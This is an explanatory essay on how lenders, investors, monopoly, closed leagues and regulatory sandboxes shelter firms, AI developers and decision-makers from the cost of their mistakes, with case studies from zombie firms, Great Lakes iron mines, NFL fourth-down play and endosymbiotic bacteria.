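When a farmer writes off his debts in court and plants again, his creditors bear the loss. Many loss-making firms never reach bankruptcy court because a government, a bank or a shareholder pays their bills. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this around 1980 in the state enterprises of socialist economies. According to Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), he saw that these enterprises faced no threat of bankruptcy and knew the state would cover their losses, so they paid little attention to profit, and inefficient ones multiplied. Kornai called the expectation that an outside body will cover an organisation's losses a soft budget constraint. An organisation that has to live on its own income and savings has a hard budget constraint.

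A state can subsidize a firm by paying a grant, leaving a tax uncollected or letting the firm charge more. Banks can do so by forgiving debt or lowering interest, which a search for cash payments alone would miss. For *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap searched Japanese newspapers from 1990 to 2004 and found 120 clear descriptions of the help a troubled company received. The help included debt forgiveness in 44 cases, lower interest in 36, purchases of new shares in 29, swaps of debt for shares in 26 and new loans in 19. Most companies received several kinds at once.

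The expectation of a rescue matters more than any single payment, because it changes what people do beforehand. Suppose a manager is considering a factory that will either gain 100 or lose 150, with equal chances. On average it loses 25, so a firm with a hard budget constraint shouldn't build it. But if the manager thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the state would cover a loss, the firm can expect 50 from success and only 7.5 in losses from failure, so it builds. Half the time the factory succeeds and the state pays nothing, even though the factory exists only because the manager expected help. An unexpected rescue would cost the state 150 without having influenced the decision to build.

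This manager has done the sums correctly. Another manager might build the same factory because he is wrongly certain it will succeed, and the state would rescue him just as readily.

### Why a careful lender pays twice

Economists had mostly explained soft budget constraints by politics, such as a government's fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin show that they can also arise when the lender cares only about profit.

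In their model, a good project needs one period and one instalment of 1, while a poor project needs two of each. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has paid the first instalment, when a poor project has earned nothing. Suppose a second instalment would complete the project and bring the bank 1.5. The bank would pay 2 in total and get back 1.5, so it would never have funded the project knowingly. But it can't recover the first instalment, so it pays the second because that reduces its loss from 1 to 0.5.

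A bank would like to rule out a second payment in advance. In the case Dewatripont and Maskin focus on, an entrepreneur with a poor project benefits if she completes it but is worse off if the bank cuts it short, so a believable threat to stop funding would keep her from applying. She doesn't believe the threat because she knows that once the bank has spent the first instalment, both sides gain by renegotiating.

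The first loan need not be a mistake either. Suppose good projects return 1.4 and make up 80 per cent of applications. The bank gains 0.4 on each good project and loses 0.5 on each poor one, so it averages a gain of 0.22 per application, even though it knows a fifth of its borrowers will need a rescue. A believable threat to refuse rescues would raise this to 0.32, because the poor projects would stay away. The rescues cost the bank 0.10 per application, which it pays out of its earnings on good projects.

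Dividing the money among more lenders can make the threat believable. Suppose the first bank can afford only one instalment, so a second bank must provide the other. The first bank's supervision makes a poor project worth more, but the second bank can't observe that supervision and wants a share of the proceeds. The first bank keeps only part of what its effort earns, so it supervises less, and the project is worth less. If the expected return on the second instalment falls from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will pay it. Entrepreneurs can foresee this, so those with poor projects don't apply.

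This discipline also discourages good projects that take a long time to pay off. In an extended version of the model, an economy can end up with either small banks that finance only quick projects or big banks that also finance slow but very profitable ones. The big-bank outcome can be better for everyone, even though big banks also rescue poor projects. So hardening every budget constraint would not necessarily be an improvement.

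The model explains how poor projects survive but not directly how errors do, because nobody in it reasons badly. Consider an entrepreneur who mistakenly believes that her slow project will take one period. The threat of being refused a second instalment doesn't deter her, because she doesn't expect to need one. A lender who always refuses can remove her only after she has spent the first instalment. A lender who pays again lets her finish, and she may blame the delay on bad luck and make the same forecast next time.

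### Japan's rescued borrowers

Economists use the term "zombie firm" for a firm that stays in business, usually with its creditors' help, despite poor profits that would normally force it out. The name comes from research on Japan, where share prices fell by roughly 60 per cent within three years of their 1989 peak. Commercial land, which many firms had pledged as security for loans, lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992.

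Japanese banks had a strong reason to keep lending to insolvent customers. International rules required them to hold a minimum amount of capital, and a bank that called in a bad loan usually had to write some of it off. As Caballero and colleagues explain, a bank usually had to hold reserves worth 70 per cent of a loan it classed as "at risk", but at most 15 per cent if it restructured the loan. The banks were also gambling that the borrowers would recover or that the government would bail them out. A provider can therefore have a soft budget constraint of its own. In Japan the government guaranteed the banks' deposits, so it was ultimately liable for the losses.

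Caballero and colleagues identified the rescued firms by calculating the least interest an excellent borrower would have owed on each firm's debts. They counted a firm as a zombie if it paid less. They left profits out of the definition because including them would have made zombie firms look bad for their industries before anyone had tested whether they were.

The sample was the publicly traded firms in manufacturing, construction, property, trade and services from 1981 to 2002. The share of zombie firms stayed between 5 and 15 per cent until 1993, exceeded 25 per cent in every year after 1994, and reached roughly 30 per cent in the early 2000s. These firms tended to be small, holding only about 15 per cent of all assets. Many stayed zombies for years. In 2002, firms that had met the test three years running held 8.7 per cent of all assets, more than half of what zombie firms held in total.

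Foreign competition seems to have limited the rescues. In manufacturing, zombie firms' average share of assets rose from 3.1 per cent in 1981–1993 to 9.6 per cent in 1996–2002. In construction, it rose from 4.5 to 20.4 per cent over the same periods. Manufacturers competed with foreign rivals, so protecting them would have required enormous subsidies, and foreign companies took over many of the troubled carmakers. Builders faced very little foreign competition. The difference may also reflect the collapse in land prices, which hit builders and property firms hardest.

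Healthy firms bore part of the cost. Zombie firms held on to workers and kept selling, which raised the wages their competitors had to pay and lowered the prices they could charge. Caballero and colleagues estimate that the rise in zombie firms during the 1990s depressed investment by between 4 and 36 per cent a year, depending on the industry. They extrapolated these figures from statistical relationships between firms, so the figures are less certain than the count of cheap loans.

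### Fourteen countries and three counts

Most later studies look at profits, starting with interest cover, which is a firm's earnings before interest and tax divided by the interest it owes. A firm that earns 8 million and owes 10 million in interest has a cover of 0.8, so it has to borrow, sell assets or issue shares to pay its lenders. Some studies also use the firm's valuation, the market value of its assets divided by the cost of replacing them, which shows what investors expect of the firm.

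The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has published two studies of about 32,000 listed companies in 14 advanced economies. *The rise of zombie firms* (2018) compares a broad definition of a zombie firm with a narrow one. *Corporate zombies* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2020) uses a third definition, with a shorter time window and no minimum age.

| Definition of a zombie firm | Share in the late 1980s | Latest share | Chance of still qualifying a year later |
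|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: interest cover below 1 for three years, and at least ten years old | 2% | 12% (2016) | rose from 60% to 85% |
| Narrow: as above, and a valuation below the industry median | 1% | 6% (2016) | rose from 40% to 70% |
| Two-year: interest cover below 1 and a valuation below the industry median for two years, at any age | 4% | 15% (2017) | rose from 70% to 85% |

The three definitions give very different totals for almost the same companies, so saying that 6 or 15 per cent of firms are zombies means little without the definition. All three show a large increase, which came in steps after recessions and only partly reversed in the recoveries. Banerjee and Hofmann's share had already reached 16 per cent in 2010, and their undated later summary, *The Rise of Corporate Zombies*, puts it at more than 17 per cent.

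Firms also remain zombies for longer. If the yearly chance of remaining a zombie is always 60 per cent, the average spell lasts 2.5 years, and at 85 per cent it lasts nearly seven. Banerjee and Hofmann found that about 25 per cent of the firms that became zombies after the mid-1980s had left the market through bankruptcy, takeover or merger, and about 60 per cent had recovered.

A firm leaves the two-year category, and so counts as recovered, if its earnings exceed its interest for two years or if its valuation is above the industry median for two years. Some firms may therefore have counted as recovered only because of their valuation, while still losing money. Recovered firms also remained less productive and less profitable than others, and by 2017 they had a 17 per cent chance of becoming zombies again within a year, three times the risk for a firm that had never been one.

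Zombie firms are much riskier borrowers than other firms, but they pay hardly more interest, about 2.2 per cent of their assets compared with 2.1 per cent. Banerjee and Hofmann take this as evidence of subsidised credit. Even with the subsidy, zombie firms slowly lose out to competition. The average one loses more than 7 per cent of its employees a year, and its yearly chance of leaving the market is 9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for other firms.

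Cheap credit has contributed to the increase in zombie firms. According to *The rise of zombie firms*, the fall in interest rates of about ten percentage points since the mid-1980s may account for around 17 per cent of it. Low rates make it less costly for a bank to leave its money in a doubtful loan, since the money would earn little elsewhere. *Fear the walking dead*, an OECD working paper, finds that lower legal barriers to closing or restructuring a firm make exit more effective and help the most productive firms to restructure.

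### The bill for healthy rivals

*The Walking Dead?* (Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, 2017), another OECD study, examined old firms with persistent trouble paying their interest between 2003 and 2013. Where such firms held more of an industry's capital, the typical healthy firm invested less and hired more slowly. If the relationship is causal, the typical healthy firm's investment would have been 2 per cent higher in 2013 had the struggling firms' share of capital stayed at its 2007 level. Young firms suffered most. With wages higher and prices lower than they would otherwise be, a newcomer has to be more productive to break even, so the rivals on whom the selection argument depends find it harder to start.

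A recession could both create zombie firms and make healthy firms invest less, without either causing the other. Adalet McGowan and colleagues answer this objection by comparing firms within the same industry, country and year, which removes the effect of any shock that hits them all equally. They add that the number of zombie firms kept rising after the financial crisis, and that there is no reason for a recession to widen the productivity gap between zombie and healthy firms. These are good replies, but they can't rule out shocks that hit healthy firms differently from weak ones.

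*The rise of zombie firms*, however, finds harm to healthy rivals only under its narrow definition of a zombie. Under that definition, a rise of one percentage point in an industry's zombie share goes with a 17 per cent fall in healthy firms' rate of investment. The effect disappears under the broad definition, which resembles the OECD's. Estimates of the effect on a whole economy also differ. The 2018 study links a one-point rise in the zombie share to a fall of about 0.3 percentage points in productivity growth, while Banerjee and Hofmann, using a two-year definition, put the long-run fall at about 0.1.

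### Sound firms in a bad year

The broad definition seems to include many firms that are not in serious trouble. The firms it covers have a higher median valuation than ordinary firms, which means investors expect a lot from them. A drug company running expensive trials, or a manufacturer replacing all its machines, can fail to cover its interest for three years and still be sound.

Adding the valuation removes most such cases, but it relies on investors valuing firms correctly. If they are too optimistic about a firm, their money keeps it going and their optimism raises its valuation, so the narrow definition leaves out a firm that they are sheltering. Caballero and colleagues looked for cheap loans instead, which avoids this problem but has others. A firm may get a cheap loan because it is very safe. When the researchers excluded every firm with an investment-grade bond rating, the zombie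 share of assets in 2002 fell from 15.0 to 10.7 per cent. Their method also misses some zombies, since a bank can make a new loan at the normal rate and let the borrower use it to repay the old one. It often failed to identify companies on a published list of Japan's most troubled borrowers.

Interest cover also doesn't distinguish a badly run business from a well-run one with too much debt. Suppose two identical hotels each earn 5 million a year. One owes 2 million a year in interest, and the other owes 6 million because a previous owner borrowed heavily to buy it. Only the second could be classed as a zombie, but its manager may be just as good. Refinancing it could preserve a sound business.

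These difficulties matter even more when the question is about reasoning, because the studies classify firms by interest, earnings and share prices, none of which measures how well managers think. More than two-thirds of the zombie firms in Australia and Canada in 2017 were commodity producers, which had probably been hurt when a long price boom ended. Some of their managers may have forecast that boom foolishly, while others may have made reasonable bets that failed. A manager who expects a rescue, like the one who built the factory, can even lose money by reasoning well.

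To show that credit shelters flawed reasoning, researchers would need to compare managers' forecasts with what happened. They could then check whether persistent forecasting errors raise a firm's chance of failure less when its bank is lenient than when it is strict. Without such evidence, the zombie studies show only that lenders often help loss-making firms stay open. Some bad forecasters probably benefit, but the share of firms that are zombies can't be used to estimate how many. Some errors would have survived for years even without lenient credit, because competition removes small errors slowly.

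### Investors who fund AI developers

A company that develops AI models pays for researchers, chips and electricity before a new model earns anything. Investors can cover these costs by buying shares, and the company never has to repay the money. Interest cover is a poor guide to such a company's finances if it has little debt, and a high valuation would keep it out of the narrow zombie category however much money it lost.

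Investors shelter a developer from the cost of its bad planning if they keep funding its losses however often its forecasts fail. Funding losses does not always create a shelter, because investors may expect later profits that justify the cost, as in the slow but lucrative projects that Dewatripont and Maskin describe.

The refinancing logic can also apply here, depending on what the developer has bought. Suppose it has spent 10 billion dollars on a data centre that needs another 10 billion and will then be worth 15 billion. If the half-built centre is worthless, investors should pay for the rest, since they then lose 5 billion instead of 10. But if they could sell the site and chips for 6 billion, they should stop, because finishing would bring in only 5 billion more than the 10 billion still to be spent. Money spent on training a model that turns out to be useless is harder to recover,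 so the temptation to continue may be greater.

Protecting a company from losses is also different from protecting a particular model that makes errors. Suppose a model regularly makes invalid inferences when it reads contracts. Its developer may have enough money for ten years and still withdraw the model next month, in which case the funding has protected the company's planners but not the model. Or the developer may go bankrupt and sell the model to a buyer who keeps running it without correcting the errors.

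Investors' money helps a model's errors persist if it lets the developer keep offering a model that customers would otherwise have forced it to repair or withdraw. The same money can also pay for tests that find the errors sooner. Which effect is larger will vary between companies and can't be determined from a company's losses alone. Investors pay for the developer's bad forecasts, while a customer who relies on the model's misreading of a contract may bear that loss alone.

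## Monopoly and regulation: when rivals are weak or kept out

A firm can survive its mistakes without a lender or a state paying its bills, as long as its customers have no better supplier. Suppose the only cement works in a remote valley charges 100 dollars a tonne. Its managers overestimate demand every year and keep too many kilns hot, so each tonne costs them 95 dollars to make, when a well-run works could make it for 80. They still earn 5 dollars a tonne. If a well-run rival opened nearby and charged 85, the old works would have to sell at a loss or lose its customers.

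The monopoly can absorb mistakes that cost up to 20 dollars a tonne, the gap between its price and the lowest possible cost. Managers whose mistakes cost 25 dollars a tonne would go out of business even without a rival. Below 20 dollars, the customers pay for the mistakes, as they did in the stamp collector's licensed shop. The managers may never notice the mistakes, since they have no other works to compare their costs with.

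### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks said that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A manager without competitors can earn a decent profit, go home early, and never find out whether the company's kilns could run on less fuel.

Economists who measured the cost of monopoly had mostly looked at the purchases that high prices discourage. If monopolies produce half of a country's output and charge 20 per cent too much, and this cuts their sales by 30 per cent, the standard estimate of the loss is half of 20 per cent times 30 per cent. That is 3 per cent of these industries' output, or 1.5 per cent of the country's. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, considered even these figures far too high. In the two studies of American monopolies that he reviewed, the estimated loss was below a tenth of 1 per cent of national product.

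Such calculations assume that every firm already produces as cheaply as it can. Leibenstein called a firm's failure to do so X-inefficiency. He chose the vague name because poor motivation was a large part of the problem but not all of it. If a third of industries were monopolies, X-inefficiency that raised their costs by only 0.3 per cent would waste 0.1 per cent of national product.

He thought the real waste was often far greater. International Labour Organization advisers who rearranged work in factories across Asia frequently cut unit costs by more than 25 per cent without new equipment. A Burmese workshop that moulded railway brake shoes halved the labour and machinery it needed for each one. For many years, one Egyptian oil refinery produced nearly twice as much per worker as another less than half a mile away. When new managers took over the worse refinery, it began to improve quickly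 with the same workforce.

These cases show that large savings were available, but few compare a protected firm with one that faced competition, so they are weak evidence that a lack of competition caused the waste. Leibenstein admitted that he could not show they were typical. He later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that X-inefficiency was sometimes 30 times as large as the loss from misallocation, but that ratio depends on the same uneven evidence.

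When the advisers returned after a year or more, some factories in India and Pakistan had gone back to their old methods. Their managers had seen the better methods work on their own machines, so they can't simply have been ignorant of them. Leibenstein concluded that the managers had too little reason to keep using them.

George Stigler, Leibenstein's best-known critic, objected that what looks like waste may be something the managers or workers value. A manager who leaves at four o'clock is taking part of the monopoly's profit as leisure. Customers may resent paying for it, but he has not made a mistake. According to a letter by Frantz, Leibenstein published no original empirical studies of X-efficiency, and Stigler presented no evidence that disproved it. One way to test Stigler's objection is to look for waste that nobody could have enjoyed.

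### Iron ore on the Great Lakes

For nearly a century, mines in Minnesota and a few others nearby were the only suppliers of iron ore to steelmakers around the lower Great Lakes. No law kept foreigners out. Ore is cheap and heavy, and shipping it to Chicago from Brazil, the only plausible competitor, cost too much. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity*, treats this distance as equivalent to a tariff and calculates how high the local price could rise before Brazilian producers would divert ore from their European customers:

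ceiling price in Chicago = price in Europe + (shipping cost to Chicago − shipping cost to Europe)

In 1994, a ton of Brazilian pellets, or processed ore, sold for 38.03 dollars in Europe. Shipping cost 6.50 dollars a ton to Europe and 24.35 dollars to Chicago, so the same pellets would have cost 55.88 dollars in Chicago, which set a ceiling on what local mines could charge. Distance therefore let those mines charge up to 17.85 dollars a ton more than the European price, a premium of 47 per cent.

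The ceiling fell in the early 1980s, when steel production collapsed in Europe and the United States and the price of ore in Europe dropped with it. Schmitz cites an estimate that Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20 per cent more than local ones in Chicago in the late 1970s, and over 20 per cent less a few years later. The local mines did not cause this change, so the episode is a good natural experiment.

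Output per hour had changed little in the 1970s but then doubled within a few years in both the American and Canadian industries, and the Brazilian threat receded. In Canada, output per unit of materials also rose by about 60 per cent.

An industry's average output per hour can rise just because its least productive producers close. If one mine produces 2 tons an hour and another produces 4, and both work the same hours, closing the first raises the average from 3 to 4. Schmitz used records from the eight Minnesota pellet mines to separate this effect from real improvement. Whichever later year he compared with 1980, closures explained at most 7 per cent of the gain, and usually none of it, while improvements inside mines that stayed open explained at least 73 per cent. Selection in the strict sense, the removal of bad producers, therefore contributed very little.

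The mines mostly changed their rules about who could do which jobs. Before the crisis, operators were not allowed to set up their machines or make even simple repairs. Repair workers belonged to nearly 30 job classes, and each could do only the repairs assigned to his own class, so a minor fault could stop a machine until the right person had crossed the mine. The mines found that for every five operators allowed to look after their own machines, they needed two fewer repair workers. At the largest Minnesota mine, total employment halved and repair staff fell from about half of all employees to a quarter. Roughly three-quarters of the repair jobs therefore disappeared, while output returned to its earlier level.

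New technology is an unlikely explanation, because investment was at a record low. Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez report in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* that steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but only slightly around the Pacific. Mines in Australia and Brazil came under little competitive pressure, and their productivity changed little.

Stigler's objection does not fit these mines well. Any workers who valued idle time could have had it while the machines kept running. But the machines stood idle too, and the furnaces that baked the pellets kept burning fuel at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Schmitz dismisses the idea that this was a perk and compares the old rules to flushing money down the toilet.

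It's less clear that anyone was reasoning badly. Schmitz suggests that managers and different groups of workers may have been unable to agree on how to divide the savings, or to trust one another to keep a bargain. The mining towns, which already taxed the ore at about 10 per cent of its value, might also have claimed a share. Greenwood and Weiss's (2013) model of the episode, in *Mining Surplus*, similarly starts with owners and unions dividing the profits until competition arrives. Each party could have judged its own position correctly while the mine as a whole ran badly. Schmitz's study is strong evidence that shelter from competition preserves bad practices, but it doesn't show how many of them began as errors.

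Local competition had not removed these practices. Inland Steel opened a new mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, but it had essentially the same union contract and the same taxes as the existing mines. It therefore had almost no room to outperform them, and they had little to fear from it. Similarly, in Alchian's race in which every runner loafs, the slow runners are safe until an outsider joins.

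New owners can sometimes force the changes that a new rival would. In July 1986, the new owners of the Robe River mine in Australia abruptly abolished its restrictive work rules, although the Australian industry was not in crisis. They shut the mine for periods during the dispute that followed, but won on most points within months. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75 per cent and labour productivity tripled. For many years the owners of other Australian mines did not follow, even though they could all see the result.

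Competition also left some waste in place, because a mine only has to improve enough to keep its customers. One Minnesota mine reopened without a union in 1990, and its productivity soon reached four times its 1980 level, while the mines that kept their unions reached three times or less. Another mine survived the 1980s but came close to closing in 1993, then made further large gains under new owners who insisted on new rules.

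### Fourth down

Professional American football lets analysts examine decisions more closely, because every choice is on record and they can calculate which option was better. None of the National Football League's 32 teams drops to a lower division however many games it loses, and an outsider with better tactics can't simply enter.

A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. On fourth down it can punt, which means kicking the ball far down the field to the other team, or kick it between the posts for a field goal worth three points. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the other team takes over the ball where the play ended.

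Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize*, used play-by-play records of 732 football games from 1998 to 2000 to compare kicking with going for it. He valued each position on the field as the number of points by which the team with the ball can expect to outscore its opponent from there on. Each position's value depends on the values of the positions that tend to follow it, so he had to estimate them all together. He restricted the main analysis to the first quarter, when neither the score nor the clock yet distorts the choice.

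For example, a team on fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line can kick a field goal, which is almost certain to bring three points, or go for a touchdown, which brings seven with a probability of about three in seven. Both options are worth about three immediate points on average. But after a failed touchdown attempt the opponent starts next to its own goal line, whereas after any score it receives a kickoff and starts from a much better position. Romer calculates that going for the touchdown is better whenever the chance of success exceeds 18 per cent. The actual chance was about 45 per cent, and going for it would have raised a team's probability of winning the game by about three percentage points. Teams in his sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

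Across all field positions, going for it was the better option on 1,068 first-quarter fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them, or 90 per cent. They rarely made the opposite error, going for it in only nine of the 1,604 cases where kicking was better.

Coaches have several possible defences, and Romer checked them against the data.

- A coach might sensibly prefer safe points. But seven points raise the probability of winning 2.4 times as much as three points do, slightly more than in proportion, so caution about points doesn't justify the kick. Teams were also too cautious when they were behind and should have welcomed risk.
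- A coach knows things about his players and the weather that averages leave out. This could explain some kicks, but hardly all of them. On 512 fourth downs in a team's own half where the analysis favoured going for it, teams did so seven times.
- Romer had too few fourth-down attempts to work with, so he estimated the chances of success from third downs, when teams might play differently. He compared the estimates with 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts from all four quarters, leaving out overtime and the last two minutes of each half, and the average difference was close to zero.
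- A failed attempt might demoralize the team. Romer looked at what happened after 636 very bad plays and found no sign of it.

More recently, *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) criticized analysts for trusting their uncertain estimates too much, and recommended a choice only where the data support it with confidence. Even by this stricter standard, coaches went for it too rarely.

### Why nobody had to stop kicking

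Romer chose to study football because competition for coaching jobs is intense, and he did not think the industry was sheltered. Coaches earned about 3 million dollars a year, more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, and each could study what all the others did. This competition makes their persistent error more surprising.

The error survives partly because it is small. Romer estimates that better fourth-down decisions would win a team about one extra game every three seasons. Chance alone makes an average team's record vary by about two wins in a 16-game season. A team that improved only this decision would have to play for about 140 seasons before its expected gain was twice the random variation in its average record. An owner who judged coaches by their results could not have seen the difference. Even in a league open to new teams, competition would be slow to remove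 such a small error.

The teams also shared the error. Every win for one team is a loss for another, so no team falls behind when all 32 kick too often. A team that stopped would gain at the others' expense, but the closed league limited the number of people who could try. Thirty-two coaches with similar training made these decisions, and a mathematician who knew better could not enter a new team.

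Romer suggested that the coaches might be trying to win but misjudging how, or that they, the owners or the fans might dislike failed gambles enough to give up some wins. In his example, the second explanation would require a decision-maker to weigh a fall in the probability of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise. He proposed testing the explanations by watching whether the kicks became rarer as data and analysis spread, as they should if coaches were making mistakes rather than following preferences.

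For a long time, little changed. Romer notes that Carter and Machol had already found the same conservatism in 1978. In the year a journal published Romer's paper, an ESPN magazine article described professional football as an industry that would rather resist a useful idea than rethink its old ones. In 2013, two analysts helped the *New York Times* build a program that published the recommended choice during games. *What was lost*, which covers events up to 2015, reports no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions after Romer's paper.

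Then they did change. Fox Sports compared decisions on fourth down with one yard to go, ten years apart.

| Fourth down, one yard to go | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams went for it, whole field | 42% | 71% |
| Attempts that succeeded, whole field | 65% | 71% |
| Teams went for it, opponent's half | 70% | 88% |
| Attempts that succeeded, opponent's half | 64% | 72% |

NFL teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts each in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that over nine seasons coaches became more willing to take risks everywhere on the field, especially in the opponent's half.

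If coaches had once gone for it only when they had private reasons to expect success, the success rate in the table should have fallen as attempts increased. It rose slightly, though better offences may have contributed.

By Romer's test, this favours the view that coaches had been making a mistake, but it doesn't quite prove it. A coach may get more blame for failing with an unusual choice than with a conventional one, so he may kick to protect his job. Once enough others go for it, he can safely do the same without having changed his mind about the odds. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* dates the acceleration to 2017, when aggressive play helped Philadelphia win the championship. A famous success like that fits either explanation, because it would both teach other coaches and protect them from blame.

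That acceleration came about four decades after the 1978 analysis. No team left the league in that time for kicking too often. The same clubs changed their behaviour, as the mines did, although so many coaches leave each year that some of the change probably came from new coaches rather than from existing ones learning.

### Protection on purpose

The mines and the football league became shelters by accident, but governments also keep rivals out deliberately to give new producers time to improve. According to the infant-industry argument, a new industry may have high costs only because it lacks experience, and a temporary tariff on imports will let it gain that experience. Economists usually add that the industry must eventually survive without the tariff, and that the later benefits must repay what its customers lost in the meantime.

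The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a tariff costs a country 10 million dollars a year, and once it ends, the mature industry benefits the country by 5 million a year forever. If we discount future sums at 5 per cent a year, eight years of protection cost about 65 million in today's money and bring benefits worth about 68 million. A ninth year raises the cost to about 71 million and lowers the benefits to about 64 million, so the protection costs more than it returns.

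In the ninth year, though, the money already spent can't be recovered, and the industry may threaten to close if the tariff ends. The government then finds it as hard to refuse an extension as Dewatripont and Maskin's lender finds it to refuse more funding for a half-finished project. Managers who expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

The iron mines learned very little from time alone. They were protected for nearly a century, and their productivity was flat in the last decade of that period. Instruction wasn't enough either for the factories that returned to their old methods after the advisers left. In the 1980s, by contrast, the mines suffered a loss that affected people who could respond while there was still time. A tariff that falls a little each year might have the same effect more gently. Competition among several domestic firms behind the tariff might also work, provided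 they are free to work differently from one another, which Inland Steel was not.

The mines' recovery doesn't mean that a government should suddenly expose every protected industry to competition. The mines were mature businesses with working equipment, nearby customers and a lot of slack, so they could halve their workforce and still produce. A new industry may have high costs because its firms haven't yet learned the work. In that case they have no comparable slack to cut, and sudden competition would close them before anyone found out whether they could learn.

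Regulators can also shelter a company from rules rather than from rivals. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under official supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes for AI systems. Suppose a company has built a model that screens loan applications and wrongly treats any gap in employment as a sign of fraud. If officials compare the model's verdicts with investigators' later findings, they can show the company the bad inference, and the company can correct the model before selling it. But if the sandbox only postpones the rules, the company may learn nothing, and the error will affect more applicants later.

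A company that is safe from fines during the test but must compensate the applicants it wrongly turns away still has a reason to look for the error. If it owes them nothing, the applicants bear the losses, and the company may take longer to learn. And if the regulator admits only a few companies to the sandbox, they may come out with official approval that their competitors can't get. The sandbox would then protect them from rivals as well as from fines, including rivals with a better model.

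## Hosts that supply what their dependants have lost

The Minnesota mines could improve quickly because they already had the machines and workers they needed. A dependant whose host has done a job for it over many generations may no longer have the means to do that job itself. Biologists have measured this loss best in bacteria that live inside insects, where they can count the missing genes.

Bacteria do not reason, so a missing gene is not a reasoning error, but the comparison is still useful for explaining how abilities disappear. Keeping an ability takes resources, and natural selection maintains it as long as its absence does harm. If another organism makes up for the absence, that selection weakens, which is called relaxed selection, and the ability may then decay. This can happen to any inherited trait, including those that make an animal good at solving problems. It takes generations,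 so it doesn't describe an individual who forgets a skill through lack of practice.

### The smallest bacterial genomes

Planthoppers are insects that live mostly on plant sap, which is short of some amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Many planthoppers carry two kinds of bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, that make these amino acids for them. The bacteria live in specialised cells, and females pass them on through their eggs. For *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) examined DNA from 149 planthopper species. Both bacteria had lost many genes over about 263 million years, and the researchers found no case of either gaining one.

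The two smallest *Vidania* genomes have 50,141 and 52,460 base pairs, or letters of DNA. They are the smallest known bacterial genomes, unless we count those of mitochondria and chloroplasts, the parts of cells that descend from bacteria. The smallest genome that scientists have designed for a bacterium that can grow alone has 531,000 base pairs, more than ten times as many, and even that bacterium isn't fully independent because it needs a rich broth.

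Each of the two small *Vidania* genomes has fewer than 70 protein-coding genes with a known function. Most of these genes help to copy DNA or build proteins. The rest include a complete set for making one amino acid, phenylalanine, which insects use to harden and darken their outer covering. The ancestral *Vidania* made seven amino acids and had a genome about three times as large. The two lineages independently lost nearly the same genes, which suggests they may have lost almost everything this bacterium can do without.

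The insect probably supplies much of what the bacteria can no longer make. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has more than 30 genes for copying DNA, while *Vidania* genomes have two to eight. The two smallest *Vidania* genomes also lack all the genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that deliver them for protein-building. Michalik and colleagues infer from these gaps that the host supplies the enzymes, but did not observe any entering the bacteria. The evidence is more direct for *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism with one bacterium inside it. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* identifies several proteins that the host makes and sends into the bacterium, and notes that such proteins control when the bacterium divides.

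Another puzzle is how some of these bacteria maintain a membrane. *Tremblaya*, which lives in mealybugs, has about 120 protein-coding genes and no recognisable ones for making fats or cell walls, or for moving molecules across membranes. In *A bacterial endosymbiont with a highly reduced genome*, Leprich, Aaron and colleagues (2026) used electron microscopes to map a whole insect cell containing the bacteria. About 53 per cent of the cell's mitochondria, which supply it with energy, were touching *Tremblaya*, and small bridge-like structures spanned the points of contact. In other cells, fats and other molecules cross at similar contacts, so the mitochondria may be providing the bacterium's membrane material, although the images do not show whether anything passes between them.

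Selection on the insects limits how much the bacteria can lose. An insect whose bacteria stop making something essential will leave fewer offspring, and those bacteria will disappear with its line. The bacteria can lose more if another microbe makes the product, if the host acquires the gene, or if the host no longer needs the product. The planthopper *Meenoplus skotinophilus*, for example, lives in caves, and its *Vidania* is the only one in the study that can't make phenylalanine. Michalik and colleagues suspect that an insect in a cave doesn't need the hard, dark covering that phenylalanine helps build.

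Life inside a host doesn't always lead to such severe losses. Many insect symbionts have lost proteins related to DNA repair, but according to *Genomes of N2-fixing endosymbionts of unicellular eukaryotes and host-independence*, some bacteria that fix nitrogen for single-celled hosts still have 24 of 27 such proteins.

### How much the host depends on its symbiont

A host and its symbiont can depend on each other. In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) collected experimental results for 106 pairings of a host with a beneficial bacterium, in insects, plants, fungi, worms and other groups. They measured a host's dependence by how much fitness it lost when experimenters removed its bacteria. Most of the experiments measured survival, growth or number of offspring.

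When hosts lost their bacteria, those that had inherited them from a parent lost 52 per cent of their fitness on average, while those that had picked them up from their surroundings lost 21 per cent. The loss was 43 per cent when the bacteria supplied nutrients and 28 per cent when they defended against enemies. It was greatest, at 61 per cent, when the bacteria were inherited and supplied nutrients. When a parent passes its bacteria to its young, the host and bacterial lineages succeed or fail together, and each can adapt to the other's constant presence.

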